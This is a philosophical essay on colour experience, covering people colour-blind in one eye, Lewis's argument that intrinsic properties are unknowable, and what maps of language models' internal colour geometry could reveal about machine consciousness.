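Most people with red–green colour blindness have it in both eyes. People with dichromacy, the more severe form, can match any light by mixing two others, where most people need three. Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, consider two views of what dichromats see. On the "reduction" view, they see some of the usual colours, normally yellow and blue, but no red or green. On the "alien" view, they see colours that other people never see.

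Holism seems to favour the alien view, because if yellow depends on its relations to red and green, people who can see neither shouldn't be able to see the usual yellow. But Byrne and Hilbert point out that the alien view doesn't follow merely from similarities being essential to colours. Even if yellow is essentially more like orange than like green, someone could see yellow without ever seeing orange or green. Structuralists who define colours by their places among all possible qualities can say the same.

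Asking colour-blind people doesn't settle the matter. In 1859 William Pole, a colour-blind engineer, described the hue circle as a yellow part and a blue part with grey between them. But Pole had learned the word "yellow" from lemons and bananas, so he would have used it for whatever colour they looked to him. This is why researchers have been interested in the few people who are colour-blind in only one eye.

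| Person | Colours seen with the colour-blind eye | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient of von Hippel and Holmgren, 1880–81 | Yellow and blue, or greenish yellow and violet | The two investigators disagreed |
| Sloan and Wollach's observer, 1948 | Yellow and blue | The other eye was slightly abnormal |
| AHC, 1958–61 | Yellow and blue | Unlike any known inherited colour blindness |
| RH, 1976 | Orange and greenish blue | The other eye was abnormal |
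| Wendy Chapman, from 2016 | Yellow, blue and grey | No measurements in the public account |

*Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* reports the traditional conclusion that people see a blue like that of 470-nanometre light and a yellow like that of 575-nanometre light with these eyes. These colours are close to the blue and yellow that look unmixed to people with normal vision.

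RH is the best-documented exception. MacLeod and Lennie (1976), in *Red-Green Blindness Confined to One Eye*, showed this 21-year-old student a coloured light in the colour-blind right eye and an adjustable light in the left. The lights appeared one above the other, and RH didn't know which light went to which eye. Green, yellow-green, yellow and red lights in the right eye all matched an orange of about 610 nanometres in the left. Violet and blue lights matched greenish blues of 473 and 474 nanometres. With the left eye, RH saw unmixed yellow at 589 nanometres and unmixed blue at 466.

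With the right eye, RH also saw a blue-green light as greener than any mixture of the matching orange and greenish blue in the left eye. So the colours RH saw with that eye did not lie on a straight line through the left eye's colour space.

MacLeod and Lennie also cast doubt on AHC, then the best-known case. To match one blue-green light, AHC needed a ratio of blue to red about 60 times that needed by ordinary colour-blind people with the condition AHC was supposed to have.

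Chapman may be a cleaner case. UW Medicine's *Against the Odds* describes her as the first documented person with inherited red–green colour blindness in one eye and normal colour vision in the other. She discovered the difference in a college zoology class, when a microscope slide looked pink to one eye and blue to the other. With her normal eye covered, reds and greens look grey, oranges look yellow and purples look blue. But the article is a fundraising story, so it can't replace measurements like those that exist for RH.

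### Two eyes but one space

At first sight, these cases count against holism. RH's right eye couldn't distinguish red from green, yet what RH saw with it matched an orange seen with the left eye, which could also see many other colours. If the experience of orange depended on the whole space of colour experiences, the two should not have matched.

But phenomenal holism concerns all the experiences a subject could have, and RH could see more colours by opening the left eye. Byrne and Hilbert suggest that the brains of such people probably represent all colours in the normal way, whichever eye the light enters. The colour-blind eye would then give access to only part of a complete colour space, like covering part of the phone's map without changing the map. Holists would therefore expect the matches to succeed, just as intrinsicalists would.

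A match may also be inexact. Byrne and Hilbert note that people sometimes accept two lights as matching because they are alike in one obvious respect. They think that people who are colour-blind in both eyes see a less specific quality, which they call "yellowishness", rather than yellow or an alien colour. Oranges, lemons and limes are all yellowish, but people with normal vision see this quality only as part of a more specific colour.

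Structuralists might welcome this proposal because it implies that removing one set of contrasts makes the remaining qualities less definite, much as Lau's flash has no particular colour. But Byrne and Hilbert base it on the information that the remaining colour signals carry, not on holism. Intrinsicalists can accept it by saying that yellowishness has a quality of its own.

RH had never noticed that the two eyes differed, and neither had four earlier people with similar conditions. People can therefore overlook a large difference in their own experience, so failing to notice a small change in red would prove little.

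### If one colour differs, does every colour?

Allen doubts that the matching structures in the 93-colour study show that people see the same colours. Allen argues that one difference in a structure changes the relationships throughout it, so two people who see red differently also see every other colour differently, even if their structures match. Intrinsicalists who think that A, B and C could replace red, green and blue can accept this.

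For relational structuralists, a difference in one colour experience can spread to all the others, and this causes more trouble when two people's structures don't quite match. Suppose two people's maps of 93 colours agree except about one shade of red. At most 92 of the 4,278 distances between colours will differ, or about 2 per cent. But each of the other 92 colours is placed partly by its distance from that red, so if all those distances differ, all 93 colours have different places in the two maps. A strict structuralist then has to say that the two people have no colour experience in common. People's colour spaces probably always differ somewhere, so on this view perhaps no two people have ever had the same colour experience.

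Critics of holism about meaning have raised a similar problem, that people who never meant the same thing by any word could hardly communicate. Kob replies that colour experiences don't have to be public in this way. People may experience colours quite differently without noticing, because rough colour words are enough for everyday purposes. Finding such differences is one of researchers' aims.

Kob's main reply is that the science needs only methodological holism. Researchers can identify a colour experience or a pattern of brain activity by its relations without assuming that those relations make it what it is. This is a good defence of comparing brains with quality spaces, but it doesn't defend relational structuralism, and Kob doesn't claim that it does.

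Kob also points out that structures can be more or less similar. Researchers can correlate two tables of distances, or fit two people's neural patterns into a common space with more dimensions. Some studies of this kind have found both shared structure and individual variation.

Structuralists can use degrees of similarity to answer Allen. In the example, the odd shade of red differs in up to 92 of its distances from other colours, but every other colour differs in only one. Structuralists can therefore say that the two people see that red differently and the other colours almost alike. Similarly, we call two people equally tall even if their heights differ by a millimetre.

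This makes holism more believable but harder to test, because losing a few colours distant from red might change red too little for anyone to notice. Structuralists also have to decide how to measure the similarity between two people's reds. Nobody experiences both reds, so we can't use felt similarity to decide which measure is right.

### What would count against each view

People who lost or gained a large part of their colour space would be the most useful cases. University of Washington Magazine's *A cure for color blindness could be just a gene away* describes two colour-blind adult monkeys that learned to distinguish new colours after gene therapy and could still do so three years later. The researchers are now working on a similar treatment for people.

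Suppose the treatment enabled someone who was colour-blind in both eyes to see red and green. If lemons and the sky looked exactly as before, that would count against structuralists who define a colour by its place among the colours a person can experience, because the old yellow and blue would have stayed the same while that range of colours changed greatly. Structuralists could still fall back on defining colours by their places among all possible qualities.

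If lemons and the sky looked different than before while producing the same activity in the visual system, that would count against intrinsicalists who think this activity alone determines how a colour looks. But other intrinsicalists could say that the new wiring had changed the experience's intrinsic quality, much as hands change a rubber band's shape by stretching it.

Nobody has obtained either result. Treating only one eye would leave the other for comparison, but it would also give the person a single, larger space, as in Chapman's case. The person would therefore have to compare colours before and after treatment from memory.

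## Whether intrinsic qualities could be known from outside

A patient who gains new colours can at least remember how lemons used to look, but everyone else has to rely on the patient's words, behaviour and brain activity. If experiences have intrinsic qualities, it is unclear how this evidence could reveal them. Lewis argued that no evidence could reveal the intrinsic nature of even the simplest things in physics.

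### Swapping the properties behind the roles

The argument is in the 2009 essay "Ramseyan Humility". Rae Langton used "humility" to name a view she found in Kant, that people cannot know the intrinsic properties of things.

Lewis asks us to suppose that physicists have a true, complete theory of the basic properties. Terms such as "charge" get their meaning from the theory, while the rest of our language is rich enough to describe anything people could observe. We can turn the theory into a Ramsey sentence by replacing each theoretical term with "something that plays this role", as Clark did with the similarities among colours.

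Suppose the whole theory has just two theoretical terms, "dax" and "wug", and two laws. Particles with dax repel one another, and particles with wug attract one another. The Ramsey sentence is then "There are two properties such that particles with one of them repel one another and particles with the other attract one another." Let X and Y be the properties that actually play these roles. The table compares the actual world with one in which X and Y have swapped roles.

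| | Behind repulsion | Behind attraction | What people observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | X | Y | Some pairs fly apart and others come together |
| Swapped world | Y | X | Exactly the same |

The swap has to change both where the properties occur and what laws they follow. If only the laws changed, particles that used to fly apart would come together, and anyone could see the difference.

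Lewis's reasoning goes as follows.

1. The theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences.
2. So any observation that supports the theory supports the Ramsey sentence equally.
3. The Ramsey sentence is true whichever properties play the roles.
4. Other properties could have played them.
5. So no observation can show which properties do.

Step 4 rests on Lewis's principle that any two distinct things can occur together or apart. A property could therefore have had other effects instead of its usual ones.

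An irregular structure protects against the inverted spectrum but not against this argument. Repelling and attracting are very different roles, but we can't tell which property fills which role. Lewis also considered replacing X with a property that does nothing in our world or doesn't exist in it, which is closer to the case in which A, B and C replace red, green and blue. The argument doesn't depend on Newman's theorem, because the theory specifies which relations it is about.

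In *Lewis's argument for Humility*, Schwarz finds almost every step of the argument puzzling. Lewis assumes, for instance, that the evidence for a theory consists of observations that follow from it, but an observation can also support a theory that only makes the observation more likely. Schwarz describes a simpler argument. We know mass only as whatever plays a certain role. If another property, "schmass", played that role instead, the same experiments would lead people to say "electrons have mass", and they would be just as right. This argument is more convincing because it needs no general account of evidence.

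### Is this just ordinary scepticism?

Schaffer (2005), in *Quiddistic Knowledge*, agrees that properties could swap roles but denies that this makes them unknowable. Schaffer treats Lewis's argument as a small-scale version of the old argument that nobody can know about the external world because a brain in a vat could have the same experiences, so any answer to the old argument should work here too. Someone who believes in tables because they best explain our experiences can say that the actual world is a better explanation than the swapped one. Someone who thinks we perceive objects directly can say that we also perceive charge directly, for example by putting a finger in a socket.

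Wilson disagrees and thinks scepticism about intrinsic natures is much harder to avoid. One reason, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* attributes to the philosopher Dustin Locke, is that we can pick the best explanation only if some feature distinguishes it from its rivals, and the two rows of the table have no such feature. Schwarz, in *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, adds that ordinary sceptics attack beliefs people already have. Nobody has a belief about whether X or Y is behind repulsion, so Schaffer has no belief to defend.

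Whittle (2006), in *On an Argument for Humility*, argues instead that we do know which property plays each role. A historian can identify Napoleon by what he did, even though someone else might have done the same things. Likewise, we can identify X as the property that makes particles repel one another in our world. Lewis thought this kind of answer was cheating, and Locke's *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* maintains that Lewis's stricter notion of identification is legitimate too. Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different kinds of knowledge. But people who ask what another person's experience is like want more than the historian's kind. "It is whatever quality tomatoes give her" identifies the quality without telling them what it is like.

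Whittle also doubts that we are missing much. Lewis took the basic properties to be simple, so there may be little more to X and Y than that they differ. Not knowing which is which would then be a tiny gap. This is reasonable for X and Y as Lewis conceived them, but not if the properties behind the roles are anything like the look of a ripe tomato.

### Properties that are nothing but roles

Other philosophers think a property is nothing more than what it does. On this view, dax just is the property of making particles repel one another, so the two rows of the table describe the same world and there is no hidden intrinsic nature to discover. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers on both sides agree that intrinsic natures would be unknowable if they existed. Some accept that we can't know these natures, and others take this as a reason to deny that they exist.

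The view has trouble with properties whose roles match. Van Houten (2014), in *Structuralist Qualia*, discusses an example with four properties. A alone produces C, B alone also produces C, and A and B together produce D. A and B must be distinct, since it takes both to produce D, but they have exactly the same role once we replace their names with variables. Defenders of the view could reply, as the structuralist does about the creature with three equally distant colours, that the roles show there are two properties without settling which is which.

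Someone can treat properties as roles without accepting relational structuralism. The role that makes something an experience of red might include producing certain thoughts and actions, as well as resembling experiences of orange. Van Houten even argues that treating properties as roles is compatible with intrinsic qualia. But if a quality is nothing beyond its role, an outsider who knew every role would have no further fact to discover.

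### The exception for one's own experiences

Majeed (2016) examines an exception that Lewis mentioned. If all the basic properties in our world are qualia, and having an experience reveals which quale it involves (the revelation thesis), then people could know some basic properties from the inside. Lewis accepted neither assumption, since he was a materialist and rejected the revelation thesis.

Even if experiences consist of the natures of particles, knowing an experience may not reveal those natures, just as seeing a cup doesn't reveal what its particles are like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a reversed combination problem. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about electrons by introspection, but intrinsicalists about experience don't have to claim that introspection reveals this. If people know the qualities of their own experiences, whatever those qualities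 consist of, then being intrinsic doesn't make a quality unknowable.

But the exception applies only to the person who has the experience. Chalmers tentatively suggests that understanding a term for a quality such as redness depends on what one has experienced, so nobody can be certain that others use the term for the same quality.

The exception also seems to require that qualities affect what people think about them, so Howell's worry that quiddities make no causal difference matters here too. Whittle compares such quiddities to the meaning of a word that a soprano sings to shatter a glass, since any other word at the same pitch would shatter it too. If a different quality could replace red without changing anything in a person's brain, the person would claim just as confidently to know what red is like, and it is hard to see how that confidence could be due to the quality.

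Whittle describes a solution that, like the reply about striking a match, appeals to the laws of nature. If a swap would require different laws, then under our laws only X can do what X does. Intrinsicalists have good reason to say the same about red, because otherwise their own knowledge of it is in doubt. But outsiders still can't tell which quality our laws connect with a given role.

### A complete description of a chip

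The designers of a chip can list every transistor, what it connects to, and how the voltage at one point affects the current at another. They can also record every value that a neural network computes on it. All of this describes roles. A typical transistor lets current through when the voltage on its control terminal is high enough, and physicists describe the electrons in the current by how they respond to forces. If Lewis is right, different properties could have played these roles without changing any output. So if the chip's states have intrinsic qualities, more detail of this kind will not reveal them.

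Lewis thought our ignorance of the basic properties extends to nearly everything that consists of them. Whittle points out that this doesn't obviously follow, because we may be able to identify a larger-scale property without knowing what underlies it. For example, engineers know exactly what makes something a logic gate, because a gate is anything that turns certain inputs into certain outputs. Intrinsicalists have to deny that the look of red can be defined by inputs and outputs in this way.

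Chips and brains both consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, so a Russellian monist would expect an electron in a transistor to have the same nature as one in a neuron. Nobody can check this, because, as Jackson pointed out, two properties might alternate in playing a single role without physicists noticing. But it is simpler to suppose that one property plays the role everywhere, which is some reason to believe it, although simplicity did not help in choosing between X and Y.

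Russellian monists can't tell from a circuit diagram how the intrinsic natures of particles combine. In a working visual cortex, these natures presumably amount to an experience of red. In a bucket of salt water, the natures of the same kinds of particle presumably don't amount to any experience. The arrangement must make the difference, but nobody knows which features of it matter, and Goff has argued that how these natures bond may be beyond our grasp. A person looking at a tomato knows at least one result of combining them, but with a machine, outsiders don't know any of the results or the rule for combining the natures.

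Russellian monists, like supporters of integrated information theory, should therefore take seriously the possibility that the same program would produce different experiences on different hardware. Chips with different layouts arrange their particles differently, and an optical computer uses pulses of light for much of what an ordinary chip does with electrons.

Moving a network from an ordinary chip to a light-based computer is a little like carrying out Lewis's swap. Unlike anyone in the swapped world, the engineers can see that something new is playing the old roles, but they still can't see whether the change affects experience. Asking the network won't help, because its program and inputs determine its answers. If it describes orange as warm and vivid on one machine, it will do so on the other.

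### Other people and machines

By Lewis's standard, we are as ignorant of other people's qualities as of a machine's, because in both cases we know only the roles the qualities play. Hardly anyone applies that standard to other people, and most of us assume that a tomato looks much the same to our neighbours as to us. This is reasonable because we have the same kinds of receptors and cells, which developed in similar ways, and it would be strange if such similar brains produced completely different qualities.

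Schaffer's reply works better here than in physics. People do have a belief to defend, because they know a quality from their own case and can ask whether a neighbour's is the same. The simplest answer is that similar brain states always come with similar qualities. The argument is still far from conclusive, because each person starts from a single case. Disagreements over which light looks pure green also show that colour experience varies, so the argument better supports the view that people's qualities are much the same than the view that they are identical.

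It is hard to know which similarities between a machine and a human brain matter. When a person sees red, their brain has a certain geometry, but it also consists of living cells that affect one another in certain ways. Every human brain has all these features, so human cases don't show which of them the quality depends on. A machine might share the geometry but lack the cells or the pattern of causes and effects. The analogy with human brains extends to the machine if the quality depends on the geometry, but not if it depends on the cells.

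If surgeons replaced part of someone's visual cortex with a chip that did exactly the same job, the person would describe red in the same way as before, whether or not the intrinsic quality of their experience had changed. Their description therefore wouldn't show whether the surgery had separated that quality from the experience's other features.

Analogy is more useful for comparing one machine with another. Two chips of the same design, running the same program and in the same state, are more alike than any two brains. If one had an experience with a certain quality, the other would almost certainly have one just like it. Engineers could be more confident that the two experiences matched than anyone can be that two people see the same red, but they could still have no idea what the quality was.

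Our ignorance about machines may be worse in another way. Someone who wonders whether a neighbour sees the same red can at least think of an answer that may well be right. If a machine's states had qualities that no human has ever experienced, nobody could form the right belief about what they were like, except by describing them as whatever plays a certain role. Schwarz thinks we are already in this position with the natures of particles.

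## What a complete map of a machine's geometry would settle

Relational structuralists can be more hopeful about machines, since engineers can in principle map every distance between a neural network's internal states. But inferring what the machine's experiences are like from such a map would require establishing five further claims.

| Claim | How anyone could settle it |
|---|---|
| The machine is conscious | Mostly by philosophy, because theories of consciousness disagree about machines |
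| The map covers the states that matter for experience | By experiment, once researchers have a theory of what to look for |
| The machine uses the distances on the map | By experiment |
| The distances determine what its experiences are like | By philosophy |
| People can understand the answer | Partly by comparing the map with human ones, and partly by deciding what understanding requires |

Experts disagree widely about whether machines could soon be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that in 2017 Dehaene and two colleagues argued that a few simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious, while others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think machine consciousness is far off, if possible at all. Schwitzgebel expects companies to build thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is disputed before anyone knows the answer. A map of distances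 doesn't help answer this question, as Allen points out about language models that match human colour judgements.

Suppose, then, that the machine is conscious. The other four claims still need support.

### Which layer to map

Early comparisons between people and language models used only the models' answers. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the differences between 93 colours, each given as a hex code, the six-character label used in web design. They then removed the labels and matched each model's colours with people's using only the rated differences between colours, as they did when comparing groups of people. The method correctly matched 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours and 11.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's, compared with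 about 1 per cent expected by chance.

GPT-4's figure is higher than the 51 per cent for two groups of people with typical vision, probably because the researchers averaged the ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, which removes more noise than pooling 128. Distances in the standard colour space CIELAB matched only 4.3 per cent of the colours, so GPT-4 wasn't just applying a textbook formula. But the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal states, so they couldn't tell whether those states had the same structure as its answers.

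Researchers can inspect the internal states of open models. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then adjusts. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four open models short phrases containing hex codes, recorded the internal state at every layer, and used multidimensional scaling to draw a map for each layer. The first layers showed order only in places. In the early-middle layers the colours formed a ring much like the human one, and by the last layers the ring had largely broken up. Maps of pitch and taste also faded, while the map of emotions stayed fairly stable. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, the match for colour briefly recovered, then faded again.

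A model therefore has many colour geometries, one for each layer. Orange may lie between red and yellow in one layer but not twenty layers later. If distances determine what experiences are like, these layers imply different experiences, so a structuralist has to say which layer counts. Choosing the one that best matches human ratings would assume that the machine's experiences resemble ours, which is what the map was supposed to show. A match would also be too easy to find, because one is likely to turn up with enough layers and measures to choose from, and Newman's objection shows that *some* relation among a machine's states will always fit.

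The best match may even come before the model has done any processing. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used people's descriptions of colours, such as "dark green", instead of hex codes. They compared the models' states with CIELAB on samples of 122 English descriptions. In three of five text-only models, the match was best at layer 0, the table that assigns each piece of a word its starting numbers. It would be strange if how orange looks depended on a lookup table. Singh and Chopra may have found the ring later partly because it takes processing to identify the colour a hex code stands for, whereas the word "green" already has useful numbers in the table.

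Loyola and colleagues also found only a weak match between the models' geometry and CIELAB, at 0.20 to 0.26 for the best layer on a scale where 1 is perfect. CIELAB itself matches people's ratings imperfectly, so the models' geometry may not be equally far from those ratings.

Structuralists need an independent reason for choosing a layer. Someone who accepts global workspace theory could look for the point where information about colour becomes available to the most other processes. Structuralists could also find out which of the geometries the model uses.

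### Four tests of whether a system uses a structure

Paßler and Doerig propose four criteria for deciding which structures in the brain could underlie the structure of experience. They start from the fact that researchers learn about the structure of experience from people's reports. If the reports are a good guide, whatever in the brain mirrors that structure must also shape the reports in a way that preserves it. Each criterion excludes brain structures that match a quality space but don't shape reports in this way.

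**Sensitivity** requires that changing the structure changes later processing. If someone moved a neuron but kept all its connections, the rest of the brain would work as before, so the physical layout of neurons fails this test. The places where a computer stores its numbers fail for the same reason.

Distances between activity patterns can pass this test, as long as the patterns themselves have effects. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for such effects in three models that take both images and text. They averaged each model's internal states for pictures of coloured shapes to find a direction in its state space for each of six colours. While the model processed a photograph, they removed the part of its state that lay along one colour's direction and added the same amount along another's. After one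 such swap, a model given a picture of a red rose described a blue one. Swaps of this kind changed the reported colour in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers also tried directions that a simple classifier had learned for detecting colours. In two of the three models, swapping these worked less than 4 per cent of the time. So a researcher may be able to read a colour from a model's state along a direction that has little effect on what the model does.

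The effects also have to be organised, meaning that similar states have similar effects. Paßler and Doerig contrast Paul Revere's signal, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea, with a lantern whose brightness shows the size of the army. Only the second signal is organised, because a slightly brighter light means a slightly larger army.

They think the cause-effect structures of integrated information theory fail this test. Cutting a currently inactive connection changes such a structure but doesn't change what the person is doing or reporting. Supporters of the theory can reply that an experience might change without the person's reports changing, but they would then be rejecting the assumption behind all four criteria.

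A map of how a model represents the days of the week can suggest more organisation than the model has. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models represent the days in a ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) drew a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's states for the seven days and moved the model's state along it in equal steps. In an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. They found no good evidence that points between two days stood for times of day or for uncertainty about which day it was. The model seems to have seven separate states, and the points between them seem to come only from the curve the researchers drew.

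Hues may be different. Savietto and colleagues mapped 100 hues and found states all the way round a ring, although the greens were bunched together.

**Exploitation.** Later processes have to use the relations between states, as well as the states themselves. Suppose similar colours produce overlapping patterns in V4, but the next stage of processing passes on only the strongest signal. The signal for orange would then differ as much from the signal for red as from that for blue, and the overlap in V4 would have no effect on similarity judgements.

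In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, which represents the months in a circle, doesn't use that circle to add months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, although it could get the same answer by going halfway round the circle. The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model then gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

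The evidence for colour is more encouraging. Savietto and colleagues asked their models which of several coloured squares was most like a target. The models' confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with the similarity of their internal states for the colours, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around a standard colour wheel. But internal similarity was no better overall than the colour wheel at predicting which square a model chose, and a correlation doesn't prove that the model used those similarities. A stronger test would be to shift a model's state for orange towards its state for blue and see whether it judged the two colours to be more alike.

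What a structure is about depends on its context, meaning what feeds into it and what uses it. Colours can vary from red to green and from yellow to blue, while emotions can vary from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Paßler and Doerig point out that the two resulting spaces could have the same shape. If someone swapped the groups of neurons behind these spaces and connected each group in the other's place, each would take over the other's role.

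A text-only model's context is text, and Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such a model's colour geometry may reflect how people use colour words. The geometry would then match the colours themselves only because the pattern of word use does. Consistent with this, Loyola and colleagues found that descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB three to four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

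Williams thinks that what a ring in a model represents depends partly on what the model's training rewarded. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write but get the fact wrong. Training only on prediction rewards the model for matching what people write, whereas further training on people's ratings of its answers can also reward it for getting the facts right. A ring might therefore represent real colours in one model and only patterns of words in another.

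This criterion is awkward for relational structuralists. If context makes a space one of colours rather than emotions, then similarities between experiences don't completely determine what those experiences are like. Structuralists could say that context only helps researchers work out which experiences they have mapped, but they would then need a structural difference between colours and emotions to explain why the two feel different.

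The criteria also support claims about machines less well than claims about people, because a language model's colour ratings may reflect human experiences instead of its own. A structure could meet all four criteria, and shape everything the model says about colour, even if the model's own experiences were completely different. Meeting the criteria shows that the structure is part of how the model works, but it would take a further argument to show that the model has experiences with that structure.

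### One ring, five conclusions

Suppose a vision-language model's hues form a ring that matches the human one and is irregular enough that the two can be aligned in only one way. Suppose also that the ring passes all four tests and, as before, that the model is conscious. The model now processes a picture of a ripe tomato.

| View | How the tomato looks to the model | What the map leaves out |
|---|---|---|
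| Relational structuralism | Red, or very nearly, if the model feels the distances as similarities | Whether it does feel them |
| Intrinsicalism | Perhaps red, or perhaps some other quality in the same place | The quality itself |
| Russellian monism | Unknown, if quiddities affect which quality it is | The natures of the chip's particles and how they combine |
| Integrated information theory | Unknown | How the parts of the hardware affect one another |
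| Illusionism | It has no phenomenal look, for the model or for us | How the model represents its own states |

Structuralists should say "very nearly" because a hue ring is only part of a quality space. This model can't smell or feel pain, and on a strict version of phenomenal holism, the missing contrasts would make its red at least slightly different from ours.

Intrinsicalists can learn more from a mismatch between the model's colour geometry and ours than from a match. If distances in the model's geometry track felt similarities, most intrinsicalists would conclude from a differently shaped colour ring that at least some of the model's qualities differ from ours. If the rings match, the quality in red's position could still be red or something else, and the analogy with people is only a weak reason to favour red.

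Russellian monists who think that quiddities explain only why there is experience at all could agree with structuralists about its character. Those who think quiddities also determine that character face the problem that the hardware's intrinsic natures are unknowable, and no map of distances can reveal them.

According to integrated information theory, the map describes the wrong thing, because the same program could produce different experiences on different hardware. Computational functionalists disagree, but they also think distances alone are not enough. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if consciousness depends on a system's functional structure, any physical system that really has the relevant structure shares whatever matters for consciousness. To identify that structure, researchers would have to know how every possible intervention,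 inside or outside the system, would change everything they could measure. Two networks with identical distances between their states could respond differently to such interventions.

Illusionists would ignore the ring at first and look for the introspective mechanisms that Frankish describes. Output stating that red has an indescribable inner quality wouldn't be enough evidence of them, since the model could have learned that sentence from human writing. To find them, engineers would have to study what the model's states do as well as how far apart they are.

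### Geometry with no human counterpart

A machine's map might not resemble any human quality space, especially if the machine doesn't learn from human writing. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained simple agents that began without a language and developed their own signals because they needed them to complete a task. Wu and Xiao deliberately leave open whether the agents feel anything, and they weren't studying quality spaces. But a more capable machine that learned this way, with sensors unlike our senses, could develop a geometry that nobody would recognise.

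A machine's camera might have four kinds of colour receptor instead of three. These could provide a lightness scale and three colour scales, one more than human vision has. Hue would then be a direction in three-dimensional space, and the hues would cover the surface of a sphere instead of forming a ring.

A structuralist could say a lot about these hues. On our ring, there are only two ways to go gradually from red to green without passing through greyer colours, one through yellow and the other through blue, while on the sphere there are infinitely many. Each hue would have neighbours on every side, and specifying one would take two numbers, like latitude and longitude.

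A circle around the middle of the sphere might match the ring of human hues. Intrinsicalists could say that the hues on this circle might look just like ours. A holist would have to say that they look at least slightly different, because each also resembles hues above and below the circle.

It is less clear whether a structuralist who knew the whole sphere would know what the other hues are like. Structuralists could compare these hues to a four-dimensional cube. Mathematicians can't picture the cube, but they know that it has 16 corners and 32 edges and can prove many other things about it, and nobody thinks they are missing a further feature of it. Structuralists could likewise say that people who knew the sphere would know everything about the machine's hues and merely be unable to imagine them.

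Intrinsicalists will object that a four-dimensional cube doesn't feel like anything, whereas we are supposing that the machine has experiences. Someone who studied a map of the machine's geometry would be like Mary in her black-and-white room.

One structuralist reply to the Mary argument is that she couldn't fully understand resemblance in hue because she had seen only greys. People who have seen colours do understand it, so if the machine's hues resemble one another in the way ours do, a structuralist can claim that people know both the relation and the pattern. But a machine that senses magnetic fields might feel a kind of resemblance that no human has felt. By the same standard, people could then describe the pattern completely without knowing what the experiences were like. The map wouldn't show whether the machine's kind of resemblance was one that people had felt, because it gives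 only the distances between states, not what it is like to feel them.
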